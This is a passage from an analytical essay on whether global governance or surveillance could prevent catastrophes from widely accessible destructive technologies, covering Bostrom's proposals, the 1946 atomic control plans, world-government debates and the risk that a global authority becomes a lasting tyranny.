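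Monitoring eight billion people at Bostrom's hypothetical price of $140 per person would cost $1.12 trillion a year. That is a little under half of the $2.4 trillion that *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) gives for the world's military spending in 2023.

The number of officers needed would depend heavily on how often the software raised false alarms. If it raised one per person every month, and an officer took ten minutes to clear each, about 5.5 million officers would have to work an eight-hour shift every day. With one false alarm per person every ten years, about 46,000 would be enough. Bostrom says that whether such surveillance is feasible depends on how long the destructive act takes, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can distinguish them from things people should be free to do. If the preparations looked like cooking,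 false alarms could be very frequent.

A government without such a system might lock people up on suspicion instead. Bostrom mentions detaining anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has a more than 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He thinks that after a few great cities had been lost, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. At that ratio, catching all 8,000 members of the residual would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people.

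Each government could run its own surveillance system, but the global body would have to make sure that the system covered everyone. A government secretly preparing a weapon would want to exempt its own scientists and soldiers, so outside inspectors would need access to the most sensitive buildings in every country. Bostrom suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off until a danger appeared. In that case, inspectors would also have to check that each state could switch it on within days or even hours. These are heavy demands, and a government might also abuse such a system.

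Global governance would have to do far less about a technology that depends on scarce materials, special equipment or rare skills. For biology, Bostrom suggests background checks and monitoring for staff at some laboratories and licences for amateurs. Governments could also require people to order DNA from a few closely monitored companies instead of buying machines to make it. The global body would then have to check on those companies and laboratories, which is a more familiar kind of regulation. Screening staff would be most useful in the first few years of a new technology, when only specialists could use it. These measures stop working once the method is easy and the ingredients are widely available, so the same body might have to replace licensing with universal surveillance a decade later.

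### The atomic plans of 1946

In 1946 the United States proposed an authority that would deal only with atomic energy. The physicist Niels Bohr had already urged Churchill and Roosevelt to place the technology under an international organization, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) recounts. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson gave the problem to five consultants. Their chair was David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power corporation, and their physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their report became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

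Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, unanimously rejected a system in which nations would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. The group had started with this idea, which most people held at the time, and gave it up after more than seven weeks of study. Making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb are the same process for much of the way, so inspectors would have to judge what the operators intended. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also have to keep track of scientists, and probably students.

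Barnard and colleagues doubted that good people would become inspectors, since the job consisted of looking for bad faith. They also thought that inspectors who did no research would fall behind, because nobody can look for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. They worried most about rivalry, because a country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat as well.

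They proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, and run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and reactors that make plutonium. It alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and science, and could run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which contains an added substance that must be removed before the fuel can be used in a bomb. The consultants estimated that a country seizing the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

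Ownership made inspection much easier. When countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine must determine what the ore is for, whereas if only the Authority may mine it, any other mine is a "red light" as soon as it opens. The consultants admitted that some illicit work might escape notice, but they aimed for a warning early enough for other countries to act. They also wanted the Authority's plants and stockpiles spread around the world so that no country would gain too much by seizing those on its own soil.

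The plan depended on the fact that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and that rich deposits occur only under special geological conditions. Barnard and colleagues say that if atomic energy could come from clay, iron or some other common material, protecting the world against its misuse would be "vastly more difficult". This is almost the situation in Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, and the most ambitious plan of its time had no solution for it.

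Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and added penalties for violations. Baruch listed five offences, including illegal possession of a bomb, seizure of the Authority's plants and wilful interference with its work. He wanted penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible. Speed was important because a country that seized one of the plants might have a bomb within twelve months. The UN Charter allowed the Security Council to punish a state only if all five great powers agreed, so he insisted that no state be able to use its veto to protect violators.

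The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman refused to give up American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not develop its own. Time magazine reported that delegates who applauded the speech privately called the clause on the veto "unrealistic".

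The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered a few days later with a proposal that reversed the order. It would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and provide for the destruction of existing stocks, according to Soviet press reports quoted in a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946). Only the United States had such weapons. Each government was asking the other to take the greater risk first. Baruch's sequence would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign surveyors and hand over its uranium while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone knew whether the controls worked.

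The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the Baruch Plan on 30 December 1946. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that ten countries voted in favour and that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. By then Gromyko had accepted that the control bodies should make routine decisions by majority. But he rejected punishment without a veto, saying it contradicted the Charter, and he again called for a convention to ban the weapons. The Commission's report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947, though token debate continued into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

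The two sides were further apart than Kihss suggested when he called the veto over punishments the only major point of disagreement. They had not settled who would disarm first. An introduction to Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* also notes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. The veto itself was partly symbolic, because punishing the Soviet Union or the United States by force would have meant a world war whatever the voting rules were.

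*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that researchers on AI governance tend to treat the plan's failure as a warning. The failure is a good warning about asking a great power to give up a weapon it wants, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that governments would be glad to see nobody use. This is because Washington and Moscow disagreed about which governments could have atomic bombs and how to punish a government that cheated, while neither wanted private groups to have them. They also agreed on much of how an authority should do its daily work.

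The Authority would probably have protected the world fairly well against small groups, even though its designers had governments in mind, because a terrorist group can't build an atomic bomb without uranium. But states have kept uranium from such groups without the Authority, helped by much weaker arrangements such as the non-proliferation treaty. For mirror bacteria, the obvious difficulty is finding something that states could control as they control uranium. Controlling DNA synthesis might help, but RAND's researchers think that the materials are available globally.

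### Government before community

Some people wanted much more than an atomic authority. In *The Atlantic* in November 1945, Albert Einstein proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain should found a world government and hand over all their military forces to it. It would have power over all military matters, and could intervene in a country where a minority was oppressing the majority. Smaller nations would be free to stay out, though he was sure they would want to join. He said he feared the tyranny of a world government, but feared another war more.

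Bertrand Russell also argued that lasting peace required a single government with a monopoly of all the major weapons. In 1946 he was willing to press the Soviet Union to accept international control, even at the risk of war, because he expected the Soviets to give way. By 1951 he thought that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with the extinction of human life, a return to barbarism or the unification of the world. According to Jebari and Adler, the American writer James Burnham predicted in 1947 that the alternative to the destruction of civilization was a world empire with an absolute monopoly of atomic weapons.

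Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian, argued against the advocates of world government in *Foreign Affairs* in 1949. He held that a community must exist before a government can rule it, and that signing a constitution does not create one. In his view, a government can enforce its laws because most people already feel that they belong together and obey without being forced, so its police have to deal with only a few. He argued that the American states could form a closer union in 1787 because they had already fought a war together and shared a language and many customs. Niebuhr saw some ties between the world's peoples, such as trade and a general fear of atomic war, but thought them much too weak to hold a world government together. He added that peoples have often united against a common enemy, but never because they feared one another.

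The history of Western Europe partly counts against Niebuhr, because there an institution helped to create a community. In 1950, five years after France and Germany had been at war, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed pooling their coal and steel, the materials of war, to make another war between them "not only unthinkable but materially impossible". The result was the European Coal and Steel Community, a single-subject authority that Jebari and Adler describe as the predecessor of the European Union. Niebuhr could have answered that the six founding members shared a fear of the Soviet Union, and that they did not have to bring in anyone who refused. They went ahead without Britain, which stayed out for over twenty years.

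His remark about common enemies is more encouraging for widely accessible technology than for rivalry between superpowers. A cult that wants to release a pandemic threatens both the United States and China, and both can want it stopped without trusting each other much. But his remark about police makes the task look harder, because ordinary policing can tolerate a few people who don't obey, while in the extreme scenarios those few could cause the catastrophe.

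### World state or mutual restraint

In a 2003 article, the political scientist Alexander Wendt gave the boldest answer to Niebuhr, arguing that a world state is inevitable. As Jebari and Adler summarize it, part of his argument is that modern weapons have made anarchy between states too dangerous to last. He also argues that people and groups want recognition as equals with rights of their own, and will sometimes sacrifice their security for it. Unequal recognition is unstable because those at the bottom struggle against it, and because respect from people one considers inferior isn't worth much. States therefore come to recognize each other, and their wars become more limited. Rogue actors still threaten the system, so states join together against them. But any state can still opt out, and only a world state can turn recognition into a right that everyone has to respect. Wendt guesses that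 a world state will take about 200 years to form.

Even if every other arrangement is unstable, the world may not reach a stable one. It could move from one unstable arrangement to another for a very long time, or a catastrophe could end the process. A world state in Wendt's sense, with a legitimate monopoly on organized violence, would also leave much of the policing gap open. Japan's government had such a monopoly on its own territory in 1995, when members of Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. A world state with police like Japan's would have no holdout states, but a group like Aum could still carry out an attack. More equal recognition might leave fewer people with grievances, but Bostrom estimates that even halving the residual would lower the risk only slightly.

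Daniel Deudney, another theorist of international relations, agrees that nuclear weapons have made anarchy untenable, since even a small state can now destroy a large one. But he doesn't think all the weapons should be concentrated in one place. On Jebari and Adler's account, he wants states to reduce their forces, keep the parts of their arsenals separate and slow down any decision to use them. Several independent authorities would have to agree before anyone could use the weapons. The arrangement would have no central authority for a tyrant to seize, and all states, even the strongest, would come to depend on it for their security.

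Deudney's plan is for weapons that governments already hold, and it could make a hasty or unauthorized nuclear launch much less likely. It wouldn't stop a small group that builds its own weapon, because the group wouldn't need anyone else's key. The idea could still be useful where a dangerous technique depends on a few guarded facilities. For example, a laboratory might release certain samples only if both its own government and a foreign inspector agree. It wouldn't help where the instructions are on the internet and the ingredients are common, because no one could control access to them.

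Jebari and Adler, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, define a "world system of governance" by its effects rather than its form. Such a system greatly reduces the risk of war between states, has an authority that its members accept as legitimate for settling their disputes, and makes cooperation much easier. A world state would qualify, as would a voluntary union of states with ties as close as those within the European Union. They argue that either would lower the risk of human extinction by preventing great-power wars and arms races and by making collective action easier.

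They treat these forms as roughly equivalent, which may be reasonable for preventing wars between great powers. But the forms differ greatly when the problem is a dangerous technology in a single reluctant country, because a state can leave a voluntary union, as Britain left the EU in 2020. They also set terrorism aside because they think attacks by small groups are unlikely to be large enough to threaten extinction, and they think the same of a nuclear war between India and Pakistan with present arsenals. They may be right about extinction, but Bostrom's threshold for devastation is far lower, and the pathogen in his example would let a small group cross it.

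Their proposal would still reduce the danger from small groups, because states have built some of the most dangerous things that a group could steal or accidentally release. Jebari and Adler mention the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox and accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Ending the rivalry that drives such programmes would remove this source of danger, but not the danger from people who start from published research.

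Jebari and Adler discuss an objection by the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that unifying the world would change governments' incentives enough. The United States has 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a world government would have only about 20 times as much reason to prevent human extinction as the US government has now. They reply that the benefit comes from removing rivalry, regardless of incentives. Thorstad's comparison also uses one of the most populous countries. By the same reasoning, a world government would have 1,600 times as much reason to prevent extinction as the government of a country of five million people, and the uncontrolled country may well be a small one.

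John Mearsheimer, a political scientist, doubts that such a system can come about. He argues that international institutions mostly serve the interests of the powerful states behind them, so other states won't submit to them, and that oceans make it too hard for any one state to conquer the rest. Jebari and Adler leave the first point to other scholars. On the second, they answer that satellites, drones and cyber warfare have made oceans less of a barrier. Their answer concerns conquest, so it does little to show that states would agree to unite.

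They expect a world system to take centuries rather than millennia, because trade grew from about 25 per cent of world GDP in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022 and international institutions have multiplied. One of their examples is the International Criminal Court, founded in 2002, but it also illustrates the holdout problem, since the United States, China and Russia are not members.

Even if they are right, the wait for a world state could be dangerous. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance that humanity will go extinct or suffer an irreversible collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant for the 200 years in Wendt's guess, the chance of such a disaster before the world state arrived would be about 31 per cent. Ord's estimate covers every cause, so only part of that risk would come from small groups. His estimate also leaves out disasters that meet Bostrom's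 threshold but that civilization could recover from.

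## The danger that a global authority becomes a tyranny

The people running an authority strong enough to force every government to comply could abuse that power, or someone else could seize it. No state would then remain outside the authority's reach to resist it, take in refugees or show that people could live better. Surveillance and automation might keep its rulers in power permanently. The resulting tyranny might be as bad as the disaster the authority was meant to prevent.

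Each step in this objection could fail. The authority might be too weak to do much harm even if the wrong people controlled it. States might keep enough force to defy it, or the tyranny might decay from within, as earlier ones have. Even a long tyranny might be better than a ruined civilization. The objection is therefore far stronger against a world state than against an agency that inspects a few laboratories.

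### Abuse and capture

Immanuel Kant wanted to end war, but he preferred separate states, even though they might fight, to a merger of all states into one. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that laws lose their force as a government's territory expands, and that a universal monarchy would turn into a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. He had already written in a 1793 essay that if a single world commonwealth proved more dangerous to freedom than war, states should settle for a federation under agreed law.

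Scholars disagree about what Kant was rejecting. In *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), Pauline Kleingeld interprets the passage as opposing only a world state created by force, and Arthur Ripstein reads the remark about despotism as a rejection of colonialism. In *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, Fang replies that Kant thought most states had begun in violence, and that whether a state is despotic depends on how its rulers govern now. In Kant's century, "universal monarchy" could also mean any supreme power entitled to intervene in every state's affairs, so Fang thinks the warning covers more than emperors.

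Fang finds two reasons in Kant for thinking that a world state would be more likely to become a tyranny than an ordinary state. First, the ruler of an ordinary state needs a strong economy to hold off rival states, so he has to leave his subjects some freedom to trade and educate themselves. A world ruler would have no rivals, and so no such need. Second, the public restrains a government only if people care what it does, and they would find it hard to stay interested in a government so remote from their lives.

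In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the law professor Ilya Somin argues that a single vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study politics, and many know very little about their own government. He expects them to know even less about a government that deals with the whole world's problems. An earlier version of the essay appeared as *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017).

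Kant defined despotism as rule in which whoever makes the laws also carries them out, and he thought a democracy could be despotic in this sense. By that test, a global body that wrote the safety rules, inspected the laboratories and punished violators would be despotic even if every government had a vote in it.

Somin also thinks a democratic world government could become a dictatorship. He says that even if the chance were only 1 per cent a year, it would add up to 37 per cent over a century. But 37 per cent is the chance of avoiding dictatorship for the whole century (0.99 to the power of 100), so the risk is about 63 per cent. He suspects the yearly chance would be higher, because most people alive today have never lived in a stable democracy or have done so only briefly. He judges the world's average level of political development to be closer to that of Germany in 1933 than to that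 of Western Europe today.

The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that a global authority created for one job would keep to it. If it did, it could leave taxes, schools and armies to the states, and would be much less dangerous than a world government. In "The totalitarian threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan imagines how a global environmental agency might grow. Governments tire of negotiating a separate treaty for each problem, so they sign one that covers every problem and use economic pressure to bring in the holdouts. Because environmental policy affects most of the economy, an agency with enough power to do its work would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. Caplan doesn't think world government would inevitably follow, only that it would become substantially more likely. He points out that the European Economic Community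 began with trade and became the European Union.

How well a narrow remit would restrain a global agency depends on the technology. An agency that supervises a few companies that make DNA has little reason to interfere in anything else. An agency that has to stop everyone on Earth from combining common materials would need to monitor people in their homes, even though its purpose is also narrow. Anyone who captured that agency would control its surveillance system, and its charter would do little to stop them from using it for other purposes.

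Divided powers are another safeguard. One body could write the rules, a second could inspect, a court could judge violations, and states could keep the armed forces. Bostrom describes a version for surveillance, "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must approve before the system operates and each official sees only what the task requires. Somin says that federal constitutions have often kept governments less centralized than they would otherwise have become, but that in the United States, Canada and Australia the central government has still grown over time, especially in crises.

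A deeper problem is that the safeguards have to let the authority act quickly against a pathogen but stop it from acting quickly for a would-be tyrant. If any one of five bodies could block an emergency order, a hostile government could protect its weapons programme by winning over one of them. If an order needed only three of the five votes, a would-be tyrant could get one approved by winning over three bodies.

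### Nowhere else to go

Other countries limit what a tyrant can do. They can overthrow him, as the Allies overthrew Hitler, or take in the people he persecutes. Somin stresses how much such refuge has mattered to the millions who have fled to the United States and other relatively free societies. He calls moving to a better-governed place "voting with your feet" and thinks it is in some ways better than voting in elections, because the person who moves actually gets a different government. Freer countries also set an example. Bostrom concedes that political progress might end if a world government fell to a bad enough ideology, because the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way.

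Somin concedes that a world government might make it easier for people to move by removing barriers at national borders. People could then choose between regions with different local laws. But they could not escape a law that the world government imposed everywhere, and many governments have restricted movement even inside their own territory.

But the worst tyrannies on record arose in a world of rival states. Caplan says such regimes killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He cites estimates of 65 million for Maoist China, 25 million for Nazi Germany and 20 million for the Soviet Union, though he thinks the Soviet toll was probably higher than the German one. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and removing Hitler took a world war. Communist governments made it hard to travel abroad, so many people who wanted to leave could not. A fair comparison has to weigh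 the danger of one global tyranny against the local tyrannies and wars that separate states will go on producing.

A global tyranny could also arise without an existing global authority to build on. While Caplan was writing his chapter, Bostrom suggested to him that a country with a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or nanotechnology might subjugate the rest, and that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan replied that modern communications would prevent any country from keeping such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. In his view, world government will come about democratically or not at all, and the danger is that it later becomes totalitarian. If Caplan is wrong about the breakthrough, only part of the risk of global tyranny counts against creating an authority, because the rest would exist anyway.

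How much would remain outside a global authority's control depends largely on who holds the weapons. If the authority governed a single subject and had no forces of its own, states would keep their armies, borders and most of their laws. A dissident could flee from one state to another, and governments could stop obeying if the authority began giving monstrous orders. A world state with a monopoly on force would remove both options.

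The states that are hardest to force into compliance are well armed. To compel a nuclear power, a global authority would need more force than that power has, and whoever commanded that force could use it against anyone. If the authority is kept too weak to become a tyranny, it may also be too weak to compel the governments it was created to compel.

### Why earlier tyrannies ended

Kant expected the despotism he described to fall apart. The main source for the idea that one could last is Caplan's chapter, in which he asks why the totalitarian regimes of the last century were so short-lived. By "totalitarian" he means regimes that tried to remake human nature, with an all-embracing ideology, a single party, police terror and control over the economy and the media. Ordinary dictatorships are less ambitious and have often lasted much longer.

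Caplan argues that these regimes changed because their leaders died and the successors were less committed. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers go back to something close to private farming. Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms, and within a few years the Soviet Union no longer existed. Caplan rejects the idea that the regimes ended because they could not work, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good.

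He thinks successors softened mainly because they could see other countries. People in freer societies were visibly richer and happier, and senior party members were the most likely to travel and find this out. A regime could keep its future leaders from learning this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But a closed country learns nothing from its neighbours and falls behind them, until they can remove its government at little risk. A totalitarian state therefore has to either stay ignorant and weak or let its elite lose faith.

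A global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its elite would have no better country to compare it with. Caplan thinks a world of a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable as a single global one, though one of them might liberalize and make the others look bad.

Caplan doesn't think better surveillance would make a tyranny last much longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so it already had enough control over the public. The threat came from secret doubters inside the party. Caplan worries more about technologies that could identify such doubters or keep them from emerging, such as brain scans, genetic screening and drugs that make people docile. Medicine that kept the dictator alive indefinitely would remove the problem of succession.

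Caplan estimated how likely it is that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He admitted that his numbers involve a good deal of guesswork.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5 per cent |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3 per cent |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10 per cent |
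| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1 per cent |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25 per cent |

Political unification matters far more than technology in Caplan's estimates. It raises the probability of tyranny 250-fold, whereas the wrong policy on genetic screening raises it about threefold. If the world could only keep its current number of countries or unite into one, his overall estimate of 5 per cent would imply about a one-in-five chance of unification. But his 25 per cent estimate is for a complete world government. He gives no figure for an authority that deals with one technology, and the risk would presumably be much lower.

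His account depends on rulers needing other people, and artificial intelligence could change that. A tyrant today depends on officials, police and soldiers who may refuse an order. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If machines did the watching and the fighting, plotters would need almost no one except the few people who controlled the machines. An authority whose surveillance already ran on software would be an obvious target for such a coup. The machines could also keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after his death, so it would matter less who succeeded him. Writers on AI call such permanence "lock-in". It would require systems that stay reliable and obedient for centuries, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

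In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours says it doesn't think stable totalitarianism is particularly likely, because a regime that tried to lock itself in would face serious technical problems and resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world. A captured global authority, however, would face no outside resistance. The charity itself says that stopping the misuse of powerful technologies may require global monitoring and enforcement, and that totalitarians could capture the institutions that do it.

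### Whether the cure could cause the disease

The objection so far has been about what else an authority might do, even if it prevented catastrophes. Tabarrok goes further and argues that a world surveillance state would probably make catastrophe more likely. He points out that states carried out the human actions that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests, for instance, may have killed more than a tenth of the world's people.

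Tabarrok's main argument is that a global state could protect humanity from dangerous inventions only while it stayed in power, so it would put staying in power first. He expects that at least 15 per cent of the population would bitterly resent such a state, and that it might kill so many dissenters that the killing was itself a catastrophe. It would find a stagnant society easier to control than a growing one, and might suppress harmless inventions, including some that could have protected people. It would also want the most powerful weapons for itself. Bostrom mentions that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal to deter states from rearming, and his surveillance scheme relies on AI that watches everyone all the time. Tabarrok considers nuclear weapons and AI the two most dangerous technologies of our time. He adds that ending wars between states would not make them safe, since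 some of history's deadliest wars have been civil wars.

He also distinguishes between having the power to prevent a disaster and using it. Most governments could easily stop paying farmers to overuse water and fertilizer, but most don't, because the farmers are organized, unlike the people who bear the cost. A world government would answer to interest groups too, and its rulers might be able to get rich while everyone else ran a terrible risk.

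The Mongols are an imperfect comparison because they were conquering rivals, which a global authority is supposed to prevent. The step from resentment to mass murder is also a large one, given that the later Soviet leaders needed to imprison so few people. A pandemic that killed billions could also kill the rulers, so even selfish rulers would have good reason to stop small groups from starting one. Self-interest offers much less protection against pathogens for which only the rulers have a vaccine.

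Caplan's chapter gives a better reason to expect failures. Officials under a totalitarian government are afraid to report bad news, because warning of a disaster comes close to dissent. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Caplan also notes that such governments are very good at anything that takes force or concentrated resources, as when Stalin quickly built an atomic bomb. A world tyranny might therefore be good at raiding illegal laboratories but fail to learn of a leak at one of its own.

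Tabarrok objects to a government with near-total surveillance. He accepts that more policing of specific technologies, such as nuclear weapons, might bring easy gains without the danger of a global state.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković suggests another way oppression could make catastrophe more likely. He thinks Bostrom says too little about who belongs to the apocalyptic residual and how they came to be there, and he proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of it. His example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During the Cultural Revolution, Red Guards beat the father of a young astrophysicist, Ye Wenjie, to death in front of her. She comes to despise humanity, and when she later receives a message from an alien civilization, she invites it to invade. Ćirković warns of a vicious circle in which surveillance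 leads to creeping oppression, oppression makes more people want destruction, and this seems to justify more surveillance.

A novel can make this plausible but can't show how often it happens, and even in this one Ye's chief collaborator is an American billionaire radicalized by environmental ideology. The real cases are mixed. Aum Shinrikyo grew up in democratic Japan. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led Al-Qaeda, was tortured in an Egyptian prison, but he was already a militant before his arrest.

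The effect would also have to be very large to outweigh the benefit of good surveillance. Suppose oppression raised the residual from 8,000 people to 80,000, while surveillance stopped 99 per cent of them. Only 800 would get through, a tenth of the original number. Oppression would have to multiply the residual more than a hundredfold before the policy backfired. If surveillance stopped only half of them, however, doubling the residual would cancel its benefit. The vicious circle is therefore most dangerous for a government whose surveillance is oppressive but not very effective. Ćirković presents his own remedies, mapping out possible technologies in advance and deradicalizing people, as additions to Bostrom's framework.

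Other critics, such as Hobson and Corry (2023) in "Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?", ask whose security is at stake. Ćirković thinks they misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat. That answers the charge that Bostrom wants a surveillance state whatever the danger, but it doesn't settle who would measure the threat. The states that hosted, funded and staffed a global authority would have the most say over which technologies count as dangerous, and they might well decide that their own weapons laboratories needed less inspection than those of other countries.

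### Surveillance on standby

To reduce these dangers, Bostrom suggests building a surveillance system early and leaving it mostly switched off. He argues that it would take many years to build, so governments could not wait for a new recipe for mass destruction to appear before starting. A system on standby would give the world the capacity to police everyone without the burden of doing so every day.

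He acknowledges the drawback and calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes Julian Sanchez, who imagined a law that put cameras in every home and let the police switch them on only with a warrant. Sanchez feared that even if officials respected the law for many years, the cameras would be hard to remove, and whoever later controlled them might use them against the public out of panic, malice or overconfidence.

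There are good reasons to doubt that governments would leave the system off. Bostrom estimates that if surveillance became cheap enough, it would probably pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. A system on standby would cost nearly as much to build but would not reduce crime, so finance ministers and police chiefs would have an argument for turning it on. Engineers would also have to run it on real people to find out whether it worked, including how often it mistook cooking for bomb-making.

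Crises would put more pressure on the safeguards. Caplan observes that the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement accepts that the world faces a grave danger that only great sacrifices can avert. People would have to believe this to switch the system on. If several independent parties had to approve that step, they would be deciding within hours, on incomplete evidence, with millions of lives apparently at stake.

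A sunset clause, under which the powers expire unless governments renew them, would at least force a regular debate. It would work best for a temporary danger, such as a pathogen for which a vaccine was expected soon. If instructions for making a weapon were permanently on the internet, governments would have the same reasons to renew the powers at every vote. A government that had decided to ignore the law would also ignore the expiry date. A clause that required the surveillance cameras to be destroyed would be harder to evade, but it would also end the protection they provided.

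Bostrom offers two replies. A careful project to build a global authority, begun in calm times, might prevent a reckless one begun in a panic, and so reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. Even if it increased that risk somewhat, the protection against destructive technology might be worth it. The first reply is plausible if a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, is likely to appear. If none ever appears, the careful project would have created a danger without any benefit.

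### How bad would tyranny have to be?

Bostrom's second reply calls for a comparison, which made-up numbers can illustrate. Suppose the chance of civilizational devastation is 20 per cent without an authority and 5 per cent with one, but the authority adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a lasting tyranny. Let devastation count as a loss of 1 and lasting tyranny as a loss of *k*. Leaving out any risk of tyranny that exists either way, the expected loss is 0.20 without the authority and 0.05 + 0.10*k* with it. These are equal when *k* is 1.5, so in this example the authority is worth having only if lasting tyranny is less than 1.5 times as bad as devastation.

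In general, the break-even value is the fall in the chance of devastation divided by the rise in the chance of tyranny:

| Fall in the chance of devastation | Tyranny up 1 point | Up 5 points | Up 10 points | Up 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 15 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 points | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 point | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The last column is close to the difference between Caplan's figures for a world that keeps its countries and a world that merges them into one. But his figures cover a thousand years, so anyone who uses them should also estimate the chance of devastation over that period, which could be far higher than 20 per cent.

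Much of the disagreement is about which row applies. In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan wrote that of all the risks in the volume, only nuclear war gave him pause, and that it wasn't clear any of the others threatened his life more than air travel did. He added that he had never lost a night's sleep over his own scenario either. Someone who thinks an authority would prevent little harm will reject it even if the risk of tyranny is small.

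The value of *k* depends heavily on how long each disaster lasts. Civilization could recover from a disaster that only just met Bostrom's threshold. Europe lost at least a third of its people to the Black Death and recovered within a few centuries. A lasting tyranny, by definition, prevents recovery for a very long time.

As a rough calculation, suppose that devastation killed 1.2 billion people who would each have lived another 40 years, a loss of 48 billion years of life. A tyranny over eight billion people that killed nobody but made each year of life a tenth less worth living would do the equivalent of 0.8 billion years of damage annually. The total would be 1.5 times the loss from devastation after 90 years, and nearly 17 times after a thousand. This leaves out the misery of those who survive the devastation and the murders that a real tyranny would commit, but how long the tyranny lasted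 would still matter most. On these numbers, a tyranny that collapsed after 30 years, as Kant might have expected, would be worth accepting to prevent the devastation, but one that solved Caplan's problem of succession and lasted for centuries would not.

The conclusion changes if the disaster is extinction, which allows no recovery. As long as life under the tyranny is better than no life, *k* is below 1 and the authority in the example is worth having. If tyranny were half as bad as extinction, a 15-point fall in the chance of extinction would justify a rise of nearly 30 points in the chance of tyranny. Caplan accepts the principle, writing that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he also wonders whether an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction, and anyone who thinks it would be at least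 1.5 times as bad should still reject the authority.

Extinction is also much less likely than devastation, particularly if the cause is a small group. If the authority cut the chance of extinction from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent and still raised the chance of tyranny by 10 percentage points, it would be worth having only if tyranny were less than 0.15 times as bad as extinction. So it would be a mistake to combine the probability of a recoverable disaster with the badness of an unrecoverable one, even though doing so makes the case for an authority look strongest.

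These comparisons also assume that the alternative to an authority is doing nothing. Somin thinks that cooperation among a few major powers could deal with many global problems about as well as a world government. If treaties alone would cut the chance of devastation from 20 to 10 per cent without adding any risk of tyranny, the authority's extra benefit would be 5 percentage points instead of 15. The authority would then be worth having only if a lasting tyranny were less than half as bad as devastation.

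## How far treaties between sovereign states have worked

Nobody can predict how much treaties would reduce the danger from a new technology. But governments have used them for decades to control nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and have cooperated to eradicate a disease that any one country could have kept alive. Each of these weapons treaties has had violators or holdouts. A violation defeats a treaty only if it is catastrophic in itself or leads the other members to abandon it.

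### Nuclear weapons

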